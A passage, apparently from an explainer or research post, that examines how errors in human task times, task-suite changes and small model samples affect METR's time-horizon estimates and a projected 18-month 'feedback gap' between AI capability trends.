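ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. A feedback gap calculated from a ratio of horizons depends more on the horizons themselves than on how fast they double. If one of the two horizons behind Naam's 18-month lag is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true lag could be from 14 to 22 months. A 10% error in the doubling time gives a range of only 16 to 20 months. The stability of METR's trend is therefore little evidence that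 the estimated gap is accurate.

The 10% figure also understates the trend's uncertainty, because it covers only errors in human times. When METR expanded its suite from about 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, but the choice of tasks probably mattered too. METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks without measured human times are consistently too high or too low.

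The recent trend depends on only a few models. METR's early suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, though later results supported it. The estimates for Anthropic also depend on which models are included. Infobae reports that the company's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

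Whether the feedback gap is growing depends on the difference between two trends, so small errors matter more. Suppose the horizons with and without feedback double at the same rate, so the lag stays constant. If a forecaster estimates a doubling time that is 10% too short for tasks with feedback and 10% too long for tasks without it, the lag will seem to grow by about two months a year.
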